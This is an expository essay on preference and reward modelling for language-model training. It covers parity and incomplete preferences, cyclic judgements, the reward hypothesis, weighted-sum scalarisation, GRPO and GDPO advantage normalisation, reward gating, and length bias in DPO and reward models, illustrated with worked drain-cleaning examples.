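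Chang accepts that neither answer is better and that they are not equal, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, being on a par. She gives the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative, and their fields are too different for them to have been exactly equally creative, yet it makes sense to compare them. Her main argument, applied to the drain, starts with a terrible long guide that is clearly worse than the one-liner and improves it a little at a time until it becomes the good guide. The first guide is comparable with the one-liner, and a small change in a single respect shouldn't make a comparable pair incomparable, so the good guide must be comparable with the one-liner too.

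This resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable" in this way. The objection seems strong against the chain argument, but it doesn't affect the small-improvement argument, which requires only one step.

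The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity fits preference data better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that one thing is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if reason permits preferring either. On this view, two annotators who choose differently between the guide and the one-liner may both be right, and a majority vote measures which taste is more common.

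### Vagueness, ignorance and the need to choose

Many philosophers accept that such comparisons are hard but deny that this difficulty shows incommensurability. John Broome argues that the hard cases are vague. "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Similarly, the guide would be better than the one-liner, worse than it or equally good, but it would be indeterminate which of these was true.

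In the earlier drain table, for example, the guide scores 9 for usefulness and 2 for brevity, the one-liner scores 2 and 9, and both are equally safe. Suppose a point of brevity is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 points of usefulness, with no more precise rate available. At 0.8, the guide wins by 10.6 to 9.2. At 1.2, the one-liner wins by 12.8 to 11.4. Trimming the guide raises its brevity to 2.1, which adds about 0.1 to its total and doesn't change the winner at either end, but the trimmed guide beats the original at every rate in the range. The judge's reactions all make sense given this range, and each exact rate within it gives an ordinary score.

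Broome goes further and argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist. His argument depends on a principle that, roughly, makes $A$ better than $B$ whenever it is false that $B$ is better and not false that $A$ is. Critics have produced many counterexamples, so this part of his case is weak. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Nicolas Espinoza defends the more modest claim that the small-improvement argument doesn't establish which of the two explanations is correct, and this seems right for the drain answers. The trained score has a problem under either explanation. If the exchange rate is vague, a reward model that uses one exact rate is more precise than the judge whose preferences it was trained on.

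Another reply is that there is an exact ranking and the judge simply doesn't know it. This is often plausible for chatbot answers. She may not know which method clears more drains or whether the user has a plunger, and telling her might end her hesitation. If most hard cases are like this, developers would do better to give annotators more context than to look for a new kind of score. But ignorance is a less convincing explanation when the judge is the person with the blocked drain, has read both answers and still can't say which is better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments which found that some people's preferences really are incomplete, although these did not involve chatbot answers.

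An assistant has to send an answer even when two good ones are incommensurable, but having to choose doesn't show that the options were already ranked. Economists and philosophers distinguish two standards for a justified choice. Under what Amartya Sen calls optimisation, the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative. Under maximisation, it is enough that no alternative is better. Both drain answers meet the second standard, so an assistant may send either one.

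If an annotator must choose one response, the dataset will record a preference whether or not she has one. A button for ties helps only partly, because a tie means that two answers are equally good and should have equal scores. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference at all. One way to tell these cases apart would be to offer the annotator a slightly improved version of one answer. If she had been indifferent, she should now prefer the improved version.

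Clearer instructions can also remove some hard cases. Chang and others argue that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls a covering consideration. Annotators asked "Which response is better?" have to choose that respect themselves, while "Which response would get the water draining soonest?" specifies it and may have an obvious answer. The developer then has to decide whether speed is the right criterion, but colleagues can see and dispute that decision.

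A well-known objection to letting a judge have incomplete preferences is that a series of choices that each seem reasonable could leave her worse off. Suppose she starts with the trimmed guide and exchanges it for the one-liner, since the one-liner isn't worse. She then exchanges the one-liner for the original guide for the same reason, and ends up with ten needless words that the trimmed guide didn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work in decision theory, which is that she should never accept an option worse than one she has already turned down. A judge who follows this rule refuses the last exchange. She has to remember her earlier choices to do so, which is easy for a person in one sitting, but a score for single responses can't take earlier choices into account.

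### When one judge's preferences form a circle

A judge can also have a clear preference between every two answers and still not have a ranking. This can happen if she prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three qualities, rather than weighing the qualities against one another.

| Answer | Usefulness | Safety | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

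Suppose a judge compares answers A, B and C in pairs and prefers whichever wins on two of the three criteria. B beats A on safety and brevity, C beats B on usefulness and brevity, and A beats C on usefulness and safety. No single score can rank B above A, C above B and A above C. Since each answer wins once and loses once, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal. The model therefore gives each answer a 50% chance of winning any comparison, even though the judge always gives the same verdict on a given pair.

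The model can make worse predictions if some comparisons are missing. Suppose the training data include only this judge's choices of A over C and C over B. Because score gaps add up, the model will predict that A usually beats B, even though the judge would always choose B.

Common ways of collecting data can't reveal such circles. A dataset with one preference pair per prompt contains no comparison among three answers. The InstructGPT contractors ranked more than two answers per prompt, but a ranked list can't contain a circle. Any contractor who used the two-out-of-three rule would have had to break the circle to submit a ranking.

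It is fair to reply that this judge is being unreasonable. She ignores how much an answer wins by, and if she added up the grades she would find that all three answers total 6. Equal scores would then be the right result. Still, training uses the choices that annotators make, and someone working quickly through a list of criteria might well choose in something like this way. How often they do so is an empirical question that pairwise datasets leave open. (Circles can also arise when several judges vote, even if each judge has a consistent ranking, and some training methods treat the comparison as a game for this reason.)

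### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error to collect reward, have long argued about single scores. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one scalar signal. Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, made a different and bolder claim in *Reward is enough* (2021), suggesting that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, can arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that tries only to avoid hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location.

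"Reward is enough" distinguishes its claim from the reward hypothesis. The claim is about the abilities that come from pursuing some reward, and the paper suggests that many different rewards could produce them. This could be true even if no score captured everything that people want from an answer. But two of the paper's other statements are relevant to preference training: that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that human feedback can supply a reward for goals that people recognise only when they see them.

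Vamplew and colleagues argue against scalar rewards. They point out that weighted sums cannot reach some trade-offs and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering. As the safety-first judge showed, the second point is true of continuous quantities but need not hold for written answers or whole-number grades. Their practical arguments are more persuasive here. If a developer keeps the qualities separate, the system can adapt when priorities change, and people investigating a bad outcome can see which trade-off produced it. With one score, investigators can see only that the system's choice scored highest. Vamplew and colleagues also note that one reward is a special case of several, so methods built for several objectives can also handle one.

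Bowling and colleagues proved that, given some assumptions about what the reward hypothesis means, it holds if and only if preferences satisfy five conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The others concern gambles and time, because a system that maximises expected reward in effect chooses between probability distributions over outcomes.

- Independence: if you prefer $A$ to $B$, you also prefer a coin toss between $A$ and $C$ to the same coin toss between $B$ and $C$. (This is a condition on gambles, unlike Keeney and Raiffa's preferential independence, which is a condition on qualities.)
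- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$ in your ranking, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same event before two possible futures scales your preference between them by a factor that depends only on the event. This allows rewards for single steps to add up to a total.

Time matters more when a reward depends only on the latest step than when a reward model scores a finished answer as a whole. Abel, Dabney and colleagues showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no reward based only on the latest step can capture some tasks. In one example, a system must act differently in two situations but may choose which action to take in each. Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the condition on time.

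Goals with a safety limit can violate the condition on gambles. Suppose a developer wants the most useful policy whose average safety is at least zero, where negative numbers mean harm. Policy $A$ has a usefulness of 5 and a safety of 0, policy $B$ has 9 and −2, and policy $C$ has 1 and 4. The developer prefers $A$ to $B$ because $B$ breaks the limit. Now suppose that half of all users get $C$ in either case. If the other half get $A$, the average usefulness is 3 and the average safety is 2. If they get $B$, the averages are 5 and 1, which is more useful and still within the limit, so the developer now prefers $B$ for that half. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity.

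"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" doesn't conclude that goals that violate its conditions are mistaken, and it presents its result as neither confirming nor refuting the hypothesis. Whether the result supports using a single score depends on why one would accept the conditions. If rational people must satisfy them, someone with a safety limit or incomplete preferences ought to reconsider. If not, the theorem lists ways a single reward can fail to represent a reasonable goal.

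Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the second view, at least for completeness. They argue that rationality doesn't require it, since people with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by following the rule about earlier choices. They also warn that a system with a complete ranking may push people towards outcomes they haven't yet formed a preference about. But they accept that people are usually willing to trade their values off within a particular task, and that a single score can then represent the result. This covers many ordinary prompts. For example, a plumber writing a quick reply to a customer will easily settle on a balance between detail and brevity.

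The alternatives they recommend for the remaining cases include vectors, with one number per quality, and intervals, which give each answer a range. Rabinowicz also notes that vectors might represent items that a single number cannot. Vectors handle the small-improvement case if one answer counts as better only when it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The trimmed guide then beats the original, and neither guide is ranked against the one-liner. However, this rule leaves too much unranked. It can't place the long guide, with 9 for usefulness and 2 for brevity, above an equally safe answer with 1 for usefulness and 3 for brevity, although almost any judge would.

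A range of exchange rates works better. If a point of brevity is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 points of usefulness, the guide scores higher than the nearly useless answer at every rate in the range, but whether it scores higher than the one-liner depends on the rate. The developer still has to choose the range, and the assistant needs a rule for when the range doesn't decide between two answers, such as picking one at random or asking the user how much detail they want.

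## What is lost when separate scores are added into one?

Some developers collect a separate score for each quality, either from several reward models or from automatic checks of features such as length and format. Training still requires one number per response, so they usually combine the scores in a weighted sum. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) say that later work on training with several objectives uses this formulation as its reference. Any rule that turns several scores into one is called a scalarisation, and the weighted sum is the simplest.

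### An answer that no weights select

The three equally safe answers to the drain question show what a weighted sum can miss. The long guide scores 9 for usefulness and 2 for brevity, the medium answer 5 and 5, and the one-line answer 2 and 9. If usefulness has a weight of $w$, between 0 and 1, and brevity has the remaining $1-w$, the totals are:

- long guide: $9w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 7w$
- medium answer: $5w + 5(1-w) = 5$
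- one-line answer: $2w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 7w$

The medium answer beats the guide only if $w$ is below 3/7 (about 0.43), and it beats the one-liner only if $w$ is above 4/7 (about 0.57). No weight meets both conditions, so a developer can't make the medium answer rank first by adjusting $w$. Yet it is Pareto-optimal, since neither of the others matches it on both qualities. Someone who wants moderate detail in a few sentences would choose it.

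On a graph with usefulness on one axis and brevity on the other, the medium answer lies just below the straight line that joins the other two. A weighted sum can only select answers where the outer edge of the plotted points bulges outwards, and at the medium answer the edge dips inwards. If the medium answer scored 6 and 6, it would lie above the line and win for any $w$ between 0.43 and 0.57. Lee and colleagues use the standard term "supported" for Pareto-optimal solutions that a weighted sum with positive weights can find, so the medium answer is Pareto-optimal but unsupported.

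Training can nearly eliminate the medium answer even though its total is only slightly lower. At $w = 0.5$, the guide and the one-liner each total 5.5, and the medium answer totals 5. Suppose the reference policy produces the three answers equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy produces the guide and the one-liner about 38% of the time each, and the medium answer about 23% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces the guide and the one-liner about 50% of the time each, and the medium answer about 0.3% of the time. For the trained policy to produce all three equally often at $\beta = 0.1$, the reference policy would have to produce the medium answer about 150 times as often as either of the others.

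If the developer adds the square roots of the two grades instead of the grades themselves, the medium answer scores highest, with 4.47 against 4.41 for both the guide and the one-liner. Square roots make the step from 2 to 5 worth more than the step from 5 to 9, which is reasonable if the first few instructions help more than the last few. Multiplying the grades or taking the lower one also favours balanced answers. A reward model that scores whole answers, as in the case of the glove warning, would also put the medium answer first if annotators prefer it.

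### Averages and single answers

If only the averages over many responses matter, adding the scores loses nothing. A policy that sends the guide half the time and the one-liner half the time averages 5.5 for usefulness and 5.5 for brevity, which is better on both than always sending the medium answer. Because mixing responses makes the set of achievable averages convex, every Pareto-optimal combination of averages maximises the weighted sum for some set of weights. However, those weights may not single out that combination. At $w = 0.5$, every mix of the guide and the one-liner totals 5.5, so the reference policy and the KL penalty determine the proportions.

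Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which deals with systems that pursue several rewards at once, distinguish two aims here. Let $u$ be a utility function, which takes the scores $\mathbf{r}$ of an outcome on every quality and returns how good that outcome is overall. A developer can maximise the utility of the average or the average of the utility:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}]\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{r})\big].$$

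If $u$ is a weighted sum, the utility of a policy's average scores equals the average utility of its answers. Otherwise, the two measures can favour different policies. Suppose the utility of a drain answer is the lower of its scores. The average scores of the half-and-half policy then have a utility of 5.5, compared with 5 for the medium answer. But each answer the half-and-half policy gives has a utility of 2, while the medium answer has a utility of 5. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, in which one policy earns 50% more than another on both objectives on average, but has a utility of zero on every run.

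Which aim is right depends on who experiences the results. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) notes that the survey recommends the utility of the average when a policy will run many times and its returns accumulate. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a commuter, for whom driving to work may be the best option on average even if an accident occasionally makes the journey much slower. In its other example, a patient weighing a cure against its side effects cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends averaging the utility of complete outcomes where the utility function reflects risk, fairness or saturation, the point at which more of something stops helping.

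Someone with a blocked drain is more like the patient. They get one answer, and if it is too short, another user's overlong answer doesn't make up for it. A developer who looks only at average grades would see 5.5 for both and might call the policy balanced, even though no user received a balanced answer.

A missing medium answer doesn't always hurt users. If each user gives usefulness and brevity fixed weights, either the guide or the one-liner is best for every one of them. A developer who doesn't know a user's $w$, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, should still expect a score of 5.5 from the guide and 5 from the medium answer. The missing answer does hurt users who care less about extra detail, or extra brevity, the more of it they already have, which probably describes most people reading about drains.

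The usual training objective scores each response and then averages the results, so a developer who wants to maximise average utility only has to use the utility as the score. If the score is a weighted sum, the objective can't distinguish this aim from maximising the utility of the average brevity, safety and usefulness scores.

### How GRPO treats a sum of rewards

GRPO can lose more information after adding the scores, when it subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) examines how this adjustment affects several rewards.

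Their simplest case has two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1, so each response totals 0, 1 or 2. Groups with totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. A response that earns both rewards while its rival earns neither therefore gets no stronger push than one that is ahead on a single reward. The reason is that two numbers always lie equally far from their average, and their standard deviation is proportional to the gap between them, so the division cancels the gap. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) puts it in its analysis of the two-response case, only the sign of the difference remains. (The figure 0.7071 comes from the version of the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of responses. The other version would give 1.)

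A single reward with three levels would have the same problem, so this part of the collapse is not specific to combining qualities. Adding scores also merges responses that are good in different ways but have the same total, however large the group is. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captions, proves for continuous rewards that a response's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total if the other responses in the group stay fixed.

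The method that Liu and colleagues propose, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), reverses the order of the steps. It normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. For response $j$, with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ the group's average and standard deviation on reward $k$,

$$A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_k^{(j)}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

A final step normalises these sums over the whole training batch, so they don't grow as developers add more rewards. Before that step, the group with totals of (0, 2) has advantages of −1.4142 and 1.4142, twice those of the group with (0, 1).

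The difference between the methods is clear if the three drain answers form a group and both qualities have equal weight.

| Answer | Usefulness, normalised | Brevity, normalised | GDPO sum | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long guide | 1.044 | −0.949 | 0.095 | 0.577 |
| Medium answer | −0.095 | −0.095 | −0.190 | −1.155 |
| One-line answer | −0.949 | 1.044 | 0.095 | 0.577 |

The raw grades add up to 11, 10 and 11, which puts the medium answer one point behind. GRPO turns this deficit into a strong push against the medium answer because it divides by the standard deviation of the sum. Usefulness and brevity move in opposite directions, so that standard deviation is only about 0.6, compared with 3.5 for each quality alone. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this effect, in which negatively correlated rewards magnify small differences. GDPO keeps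 the deficit small, but the medium answer still comes last. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which within a group only changes the reward's weight from $w_k$ to $w_k/\sigma_k$. The result is still a weighted sum, and no weighted sum ranks the medium answer first.

### Separate normalisation in practice

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the first, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to call external software tools, with one reward for making the right call and another for following a required format. Averaged over five training runs, the smaller model's accuracy on a public benchmark was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. GDPO improved the larger model's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and its use of the correct format by 0.6 points.

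Some of GDPO's gain may come from a change in the rewards' weights rather than from finer distinctions. The reward for correct calls ran from −3 to 3 and the one for format from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily dominate a plain sum. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the smaller model scored 0% on format. *Two is better than one* (2026), which trained models on two rewards with different scales, explains that the reward that varies more dominates a plain sum, and the other loses influence in proportion to the ratio of their standard deviations. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed reweighting rewards by their variance so that all contribute evenly. Rescaling the two tool-calling rewards to the same range before running GRPO would show how much of GDPO's advantage is due to the change in weights.

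The mathematics experiment avoids the problem of range because both of its rewards were either 0 or 1. Models got one for a correct final answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult competition, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% over | 23.1%, 10.8% over | 29.4%, 6.5% over |
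| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% over | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% over | 54.6%, 2.5% over | 56.9%, 0.1% over |

Both methods made the models far more concise but somewhat less accurate on AIME 2024, and GDPO reduced accuracy less than GRPO did. The test has only 30 problems, so a gap of three points amounts to about one problem. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. GDPO produced fewer responses over the length limit in all 15.

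On four coding benchmarks, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points when there were two rewards. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about the same, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs.

A separate team at Alibaba reports more mixed results. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both methods as baselines on another tool-calling benchmark. With two rewards, GDPO was less accurate than GRPO on two of three models. With three rewards, it was more accurate on all three, by 0.1 to 7.6 points. GDPO looks like a modest improvement on average, and its benefit depends on how many rewards there are and how they vary.

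### When one reward is much easier

Writing a short answer is easier than solving a competition problem. In the NVIDIA experiments, the smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps under either method, while its correctness fell. Liu and colleagues tried to remedy this by giving length a smaller weight in the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

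Normalisation is one reason why weights can have so little effect. If every response in a group is wrong, the correctness reward is constant and only length varies. GRPO then divides the weighted length reward by its own standard deviation, and the weight cancels. (The NVIDIA team used dynamic sampling, which normally discards groups whose responses are all right or all wrong, so this can't be the main explanation for their result.)

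In GDPO, rare failures cause a different problem. Suppose a group has 16 responses, of which seven are correct and within the length limit, one is correct but too long, and eight are wrong but short. The table below shows the advantages with equal weights, before GDPO's batch step. The last two columns show a modified length reward that only correct responses can earn.

| Response | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, length gated | GDPO, length gated |
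|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 2.07 |
| Correct but too long | −0.85 | −2.78 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Wrong but short | −0.85 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −1.82 |

GRPO treats the long correct answer and the wrong answers alike, and lowers the probability of both. *GDEPO* (2026) proves in general that a correct answer can have a negative advantage when its rewards are summed. GDPO penalises the long correct answer much more than a wrong one. Only that answer, out of 16, is too long, so its length score is 3.75 standard deviations below the average. The weight on length would have to fall below about 0.48 for the long correct answer to come out ahead of a wrong one. A heavy penalty for rare overlong responses would also help to explain why GDPO kept to the length limit better in every comparison.

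The modified reward counts an easier reward as zero unless a harder one reaches a set threshold. Liu and colleagues call this conditioning, and other researchers call it gating. It corrects the order under both methods.

When the length reward was given only for correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. The weights also began to work as intended, since lowering the weight on this length reward now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

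Gating suits cases where one quality is worthless without another. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn recorded notes into short music programs and rewarded them for accuracy and readability. A program that didn't run received a penalty instead of both rewards, because it produced no music to check. Ye and colleagues used length as the gate, so a caption earned credit for good writing only if its length was within a set range of a reference caption's. They preferred this to a gradual penalty, which can pull captions towards the reference length before the model has explored other options.

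The practitioners' book *What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends gating. It describes four failed attempts to train with variants of GDPO and concludes that correctness loses its priority when every reward is normalised separately. That conclusion fits the 16-response example, but the logs are weak evidence for it because one of the four runs was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory.

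A gate is harder to justify when all the answers are valid. Suppose brevity counts only if a drain answer scores at least 4 for usefulness. The one-liner then loses its 9 for brevity and drops to last place at every weight, and the medium answer wins whenever $w$ is below 0.43. The medium answer can now win, but only because the gate rules out the one-liner, a valid answer that suits a person with water on the floor. The gate also creates a sharp cutoff, since an answer that scores 3.9 for usefulness gets no credit for brevity and one that scores 4 gets full credit.

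### Answers with opposite strengths

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA also give a case with three responses, in which the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other, so that $r_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,0,1)$. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO "would yield non-zero advantages" here and so preserve the differences. This is true of each reward taken separately:

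$$A_1 = (0.58,\; 0.58,\; -1.15), \qquad A_2 = (-0.58,\; -0.58,\; 1.15).$$

When two rewards are mirror images of each other within a group, GDPO adds their advantages together at equal weights and gets exactly zero for every response. The batch step can't change that, because the advantages in every group already average zero and the step only rescales them. Unequal weights would break the tie, but they would break it in GRPO as well.

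A zero is appropriate if the developer values the two qualities equally and all three responses are valid. There is then no reason to prefer any of them, and a zero leaves their probabilities unchanged. But three responses with identical grades on both rewards would also produce zeros, so the policy learns nothing about which response was strong in which respect.

Later papers did notice the cancellation. *GD²PO* states that GDPO remains vulnerable whenever a response is above average on one reward and below it on another, and proposes leaving such responses out of training. Its strict version drops any response whose normalised rewards have opposite signs. A softer version calculates the ratio

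$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_k\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k A_k\right|},$$

which is 1 when the rewards all point the same way and 0 when they cancel completely, and drops responses below a threshold. Both versions also make smaller updates for prompts on which few responses survive.

This filter does the wrong thing on the drain answers. The guide and the one-liner each have one positive and one negative value, with a ratio of about 0.05, so both versions of the filter drop them. They keep only the medium answer, because it is slightly below average on both qualities. Training then lowers the medium answer's probability and makes no use of the other two.

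The method did better in the Alibaba team's own tests. With two tool-calling rewards, the strict filter raised accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points over the better of GRPO and GDPO, although results varied by about that much or more between runs. On a set of prompts about helpfulness and safety, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score was 5.70, compared with 5.60 for GDPO and 5.43 for GRPO. The team used the same reward models for training and testing on these prompts. Conflicts between the two rewards tended to become less frequent as tool-calling training went on, but they persisted throughout the helpfulness and safety runs, so the filter keeps discarding responses until the end of those runs.

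Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, examined the responses that such a filter drops. In their tool-calling data, 23% of the dropped responses exactly matched the correct sequence of calls when there were two rewards, and 27% did when there were three. Whether a response was dropped also depended on which others were in its group. Enlarging the group from 4 responses to 64 reversed the decision for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three.

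Xu and colleagues keep the filter but compare the dropped responses with others in pairs. If one response is at least as good as another on every reward and better on at least one, the method treats the two as a preference pair and adds a loss much like DPO's. It needs no weights to decide which response in a pair is better, and Xu and colleagues report better results than GRPO, GDPO and the plain filter on two model sizes. The three drain answers would yield no pairs, because in any two of them one is more useful and the other is briefer, so the filter's bias against the medium answer would remain. A padded copy of the guide, scoring 8 for usefulness and 2 for brevity, would form a pair with the original, and the model would learn to prefer the original.

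## Why do preference-trained models give long answers, and does correcting for length work?

A method that treats usefulness and brevity separately can teach a model that a padded guide is worse than the original. Training on one overall score has often favoured longer answers instead. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported that reward models scored longer responses higher and that models trained on those scores became more verbose. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reported the same verbosity in models trained with DPO.

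A reward model has a length bias only if it scores longer responses higher than their content warrants. Whether a long answer is a fault therefore depends on why the model gives it. Annotators may want the detail, the labels may not show whether annotators chose responses for their length or their usefulness, or the training loss may itself be sensitive to length.

### Annotators who want more detail

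Many annotators like longer answers because they have room for more steps and warnings, but others don't, so verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The average preference for longer answers can be slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses human judgements in which chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. This difference of under 2% could mean that people care little about length, or that preferences for more and less detail nearly cancel out.

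Reward models can favour long responses even more strongly. *PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic training dataset, examines reward-model choices on 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. Chosen responses were 7.5% longer than rejected ones. The longest candidate was chosen on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems fair, though policy training can magnify even a small preference for length.

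### Labels that cannot separate length from usefulness

Suppose an annotator judges 100 preference pairs, and in 90 of them the more useful response is also the longer one.

| Pairs in an invented dataset | Number of pairs | Annotator chose the more useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The more useful response is longer | 90 | 72 |
| The more useful response is shorter | 10 | 6 |

Let $a$ be the points a response gains for being the more useful of the two, and $b$ the points it gains for being longer. The 80% in the first row means that $a + b = 1.39$ under the Bradley–Terry formula. This equation fits both an annotator who cares only about usefulness ($a = 1.39$, $b = 0$) and one who cares only about length ($a = 0$, $b = 1.39$). Collecting more pairs in which the more useful response is also the longer one would not distinguish these two annotators.

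The second row gives $a - b = 0.41$, so $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.49$. But these weights depend on only ten pairs. If the annotator had chosen the more useful response in eight of them, $b$ would be zero. If she had chosen it in four, length would count for almost twice as much as usefulness. Even if she chooses the more useful response 60% of the time in the long run, she would choose it in eight or more of ten pairs about one time in six, and in four or fewer about as often.

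The uncertainty matters in policy training because, if the reward model has learned a positive $b$, a policy can raise its score by adding words that don't help. More data helps only if it includes more pairs in which the shorter response is better or both responses are the same length.

### Is DPO's loss sensitive to length?

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute verbosity to DPO's loss. Their argument has three steps.

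1. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each is at most 1, so longer responses usually have much lower probabilities.
2. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities have sizes in the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}.$$

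3. If the preferred response is longer, this ratio is probably large, and training mainly makes the long response more probable. If the rejected response is longer, training mainly makes that response less probable, which does not guarantee that the short one gains.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because training adjusts the model's parameters, and these affect the loss through the logarithms of the two probabilities. The derivatives of the loss with respect to those logarithms are the same size, however long the answers are.

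Length matters because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If training makes every token 1% more probable, the total rises by about 1 for a response of 100 tokens and by about 3 for one of 300. The same change per token therefore moves DPO's score three times as far for the longer response. This applies to both preferred and rejected responses, so it magnifies any bias towards longer responses in the labels but does not create one.

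Liu, Bai and colleagues used DPO to train six models on the same dataset, UltraFeedback. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, DPO lengthened the answers of all six by between 8% and 41%. On another benchmark, one of the six gave answers that were 11% shorter. The experiments did not include a version of UltraFeedback in which the paired responses had equal lengths, so the results don't separate the effect of the loss from that of the labels.

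### Subtracting points for length

The simplest correction takes a fixed amount off the score for every token:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and the developer chooses $\lambda$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used this penalty to train a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO. They tried $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At 8, another 100 tokens have to earn eight more points from the reward model to be worth adding.

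As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. The model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty did not cause these changes.

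One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), a second study by an overlapping team, shows that reward models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. When the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", five reward models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of about 23 percentage points. A length penalty therefore adds to the reward model's existing bias towards confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues call this effect, in which removing one bias strengthens another correlated with it, reward bias substitution.

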